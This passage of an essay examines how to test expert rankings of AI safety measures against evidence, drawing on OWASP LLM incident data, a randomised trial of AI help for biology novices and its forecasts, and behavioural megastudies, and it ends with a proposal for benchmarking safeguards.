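The practitioners may be wrong about some of these, but the incident data are also flawed. Attacks on an agent's memory and tools are new, so few have reached public databases. Misinformation ranks high partly because the database of harms contains many news stories about deepfakes, which fit equally well under misinformation or deliberate abuse. The language models were also poor at recognising some risks. Of the incidents they assigned to weaknesses in the databases that AI applications search, only about 13% belonged there. A single reviewer, who led the analysis, checked 1,200 incidents and overruled the models on 553.

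According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP gives a different explanation for prompt injection, which it acknowledges would miss the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP argues that companies fight prompt injection so hard that few clear cases become public, so the count understates the danger.

If incident counts include only the attacks that existing defences failed to stop, they can put safety measures in the wrong order. Suppose attackers try one trick 10,000 times and a defence stops 99% of the attempts, while they try another trick 1,000 times and a defence stops half. The records show 100 incidents from the first trick and 500 from the second. A regulator who read only the records would worry more about the second trick, but the first defence prevents 9,900 incidents and the second prevents 500. OWASP ranks risks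 rather than measures, and even a perfect ranking of the remaining risks wouldn't show which defences are most worth keeping.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-wrote the analysis, described the 2026 edition in its announcement by OWASP (2026) as "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents". But a test must be able to count against the experts. Here the analysis treated the weak agreement as a reason to trust the data less, which partly explains the data's low weight of 0.25. The analysis also calls the expert ranking robust because tests of four language models, three of which had done the original sorting, gave no reason to reorder the incidents. At most, this shows that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which model does the sorting, not that the practitioners were right.

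The compilers had good reasons to distrust their data, so giving it a low weight may well be the best choice. To make the next comparison a real test, they could write down beforehand which risks the records measure well and how much the two rankings would have to differ on those risks for them to change the practitioners' order.

### Forecasting one link in the chain

Most safety measures reduce harm through a series of steps, and an experiment can often test one of them. Audits, for example, depend on auditors finding a model's dangerous flaws. A researcher can plant flaws in a model and count how many the auditors find. If experts forecast the count beforehand, comparing their forecasts with the result tests a belief behind their ranking. Cooke's method uses similar test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert.

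Suppose the expert who expected audits to prevent 40 accidents and incident reporting to prevent 35 had assumed that auditors would find 80% of dangerous flaws, but in the experiment they find 30%. If the accidents prevented are proportional to the flaws found, her estimate for audits should fall to 15, and incident reporting should rank above audits. A result of 80% would have been weaker evidence for her estimate than 30% is against it, because the company might still ignore what the auditors found.

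The clearest example so far is a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without laboratory training. A filter that stops a model from answering dangerous biology questions can prevent harm only if the answers would have helped somebody. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks.

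Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to both results. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

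The differences between the groups of forecasters are less certain than the table suggests. There were only 17 virologists, so a few different answers could have moved their median a long way. The virologists differed most clearly from everyone else on the success rate with AI, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. No comparison met the usual 5% standard. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the draws.

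The trial was also small. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, and five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so their estimates were further off than the median forecaster's.

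Even so, the trial clearly refuted some of the forecasts. If AI users had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer of 77 would succeed in only about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would occur about 0.4% of the time. The trial did not rule out the 12% forecast for the internet-only group, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time at that rate.

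The trial is much weaker evidence about how far AI multiplies a novice's chances. The overall medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial's estimate was 0.79 times, but its 95% interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecast. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.3, which is closer to the trial's estimate than the superforecasters' factor of 2. (Here too, the two medians in each ratio may come from different people.) A regulator deciding on a filter cares about the effect of AI, so she shouldn't conclude from the trial that superforecasters are the better judges of filters.

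The result also depends on which step the researchers chose. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. An organiser who tested her experts on that study might conclude that they underestimated AI.

The result also doesn't stay valid for long. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial and found that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a success rate with AI of only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may have corrected too far, and only new trials can show whether they did.

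The forecasters who best predicted this one step differed little from the whole group in their estimates of the final risk. The 15 who predicted the trial best gave a median chance of 0.18% for a large outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for the whole group. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters did think the step mattered, since their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But an outbreak also depends on motive, money and many other things that a laboratory trial leaves out. The 2025 forecasts of what biosecurity safeguards would achieve also depend on these things, and they assumed a level of AI help that this trial did not find.

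Some researchers instead test how well forecasters predict effects in an artificial world. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study AI forecasters. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe the decision's effect, which a real policymaker never can. They hope that switching from predicting events to predicting effects reduces forecasters' accuracy about as much in the game as in the real world. A good score would show that a forecaster can reason about cause and effect, but not that it knows about safety measures such as audits.

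### Forecasts of behavioural trials

Behavioural scientists have come closer to checking a whole ranking by comparing forecasts with the results of trials that tested many treatments at once. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different incentives, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 academics the results for a few benchmark treatments and asked them to predict the other 15. The academics' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and were more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics.

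Academics who were more senior, more cited or more experienced with similar experiments were not more accurate. As a group, academics predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is a concern for anyone who asks experts only for a ranking.

Expert predictions did worse in a larger trial. For *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), a team led by Katherine Milkman and Angela Duckworth tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges, including 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies, predicted the results beforehand but failed to identify the most effective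 programmes.

The trial itself may account for part of this failure. Shaywitz (2022) notes in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* that each programme had at least 455 participants and more than 1,000 on average, but even groups that large can't reliably rank programmes that work almost equally well. Suppose weekly visits vary between members with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one programme truly adds 0.05 more visits a week than another. With 1,000 people in each, the trial would rank the two in the wrong order about 23% of the time. If half the variation in the measured effects were noise, even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the results at only about 0.71.

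The two studies' results may also differ because the key-pressing treatments included obviously strong and weak incentives, such as different rates of pay, while the gym programmes were similar to one another. If so, experts can probably tell a strong safety measure from a useless one, but a regulator should give little weight to their ranking of five kinds of audit.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined a much wider set of studies, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, as in the Active Site trial, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effects quite well. Expertise in a study's field didn't improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so giving extra weight to the most confident people on a panel would probably make the result worse.

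Overestimation distorts estimates more than rankings. Suppose three measures would prevent one, two and three accidents, and the experts forecast 10, 20 and 30. A guess of zero for all three would be closer on every measure, yet the experts ranked them correctly. The organiser should therefore score the estimates and the ranking separately.

Whether these findings carry over to AI safety is uncertain. Every gym programme aimed at the same outcome within four weeks, and the judges could draw on decades of experiments about habits. Safety measures aim at different harms over many years, and their effects depend on laws and companies that may adapt. In DellaVigna and Pope (2019), *Stability of Experimental Results*, the order of the key-pressing treatments held up when they repeated the experiment, and across groups that differed in age, sex and education. It held up less well when they changed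 the task, mostly because the new task gave noisier results. Academics' predictions of which changes would matter weren't very informative. So an expert's confidence that a result will carry over to another setting is weak evidence that it will.

AI also seems unusually hard to forecast, even for people who forecast other subjects well. Alexander points out that top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. But in the Active Site trial they overestimated how much AI would help novices. Because they have erred in both directions, the organiser can't correct their forecasts about AI by a fixed amount.

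She could run a small version of the behavioural studies herself. She would pick several of the thirty safeguards, have the experts rank them by how many attacks each would stop, and then test them all on the same model. With five safeguards, an expert ordering them at random would get at least eight of the ten pairs right about 12% of the time, so a good score could easily be luck. With eight, a random order would get at least 23 of the 28 pairs right less than 2% of the time. But nearly all eight would be technical, so, as with Cooke's test questions, a good score might not carry over to ranking laws.
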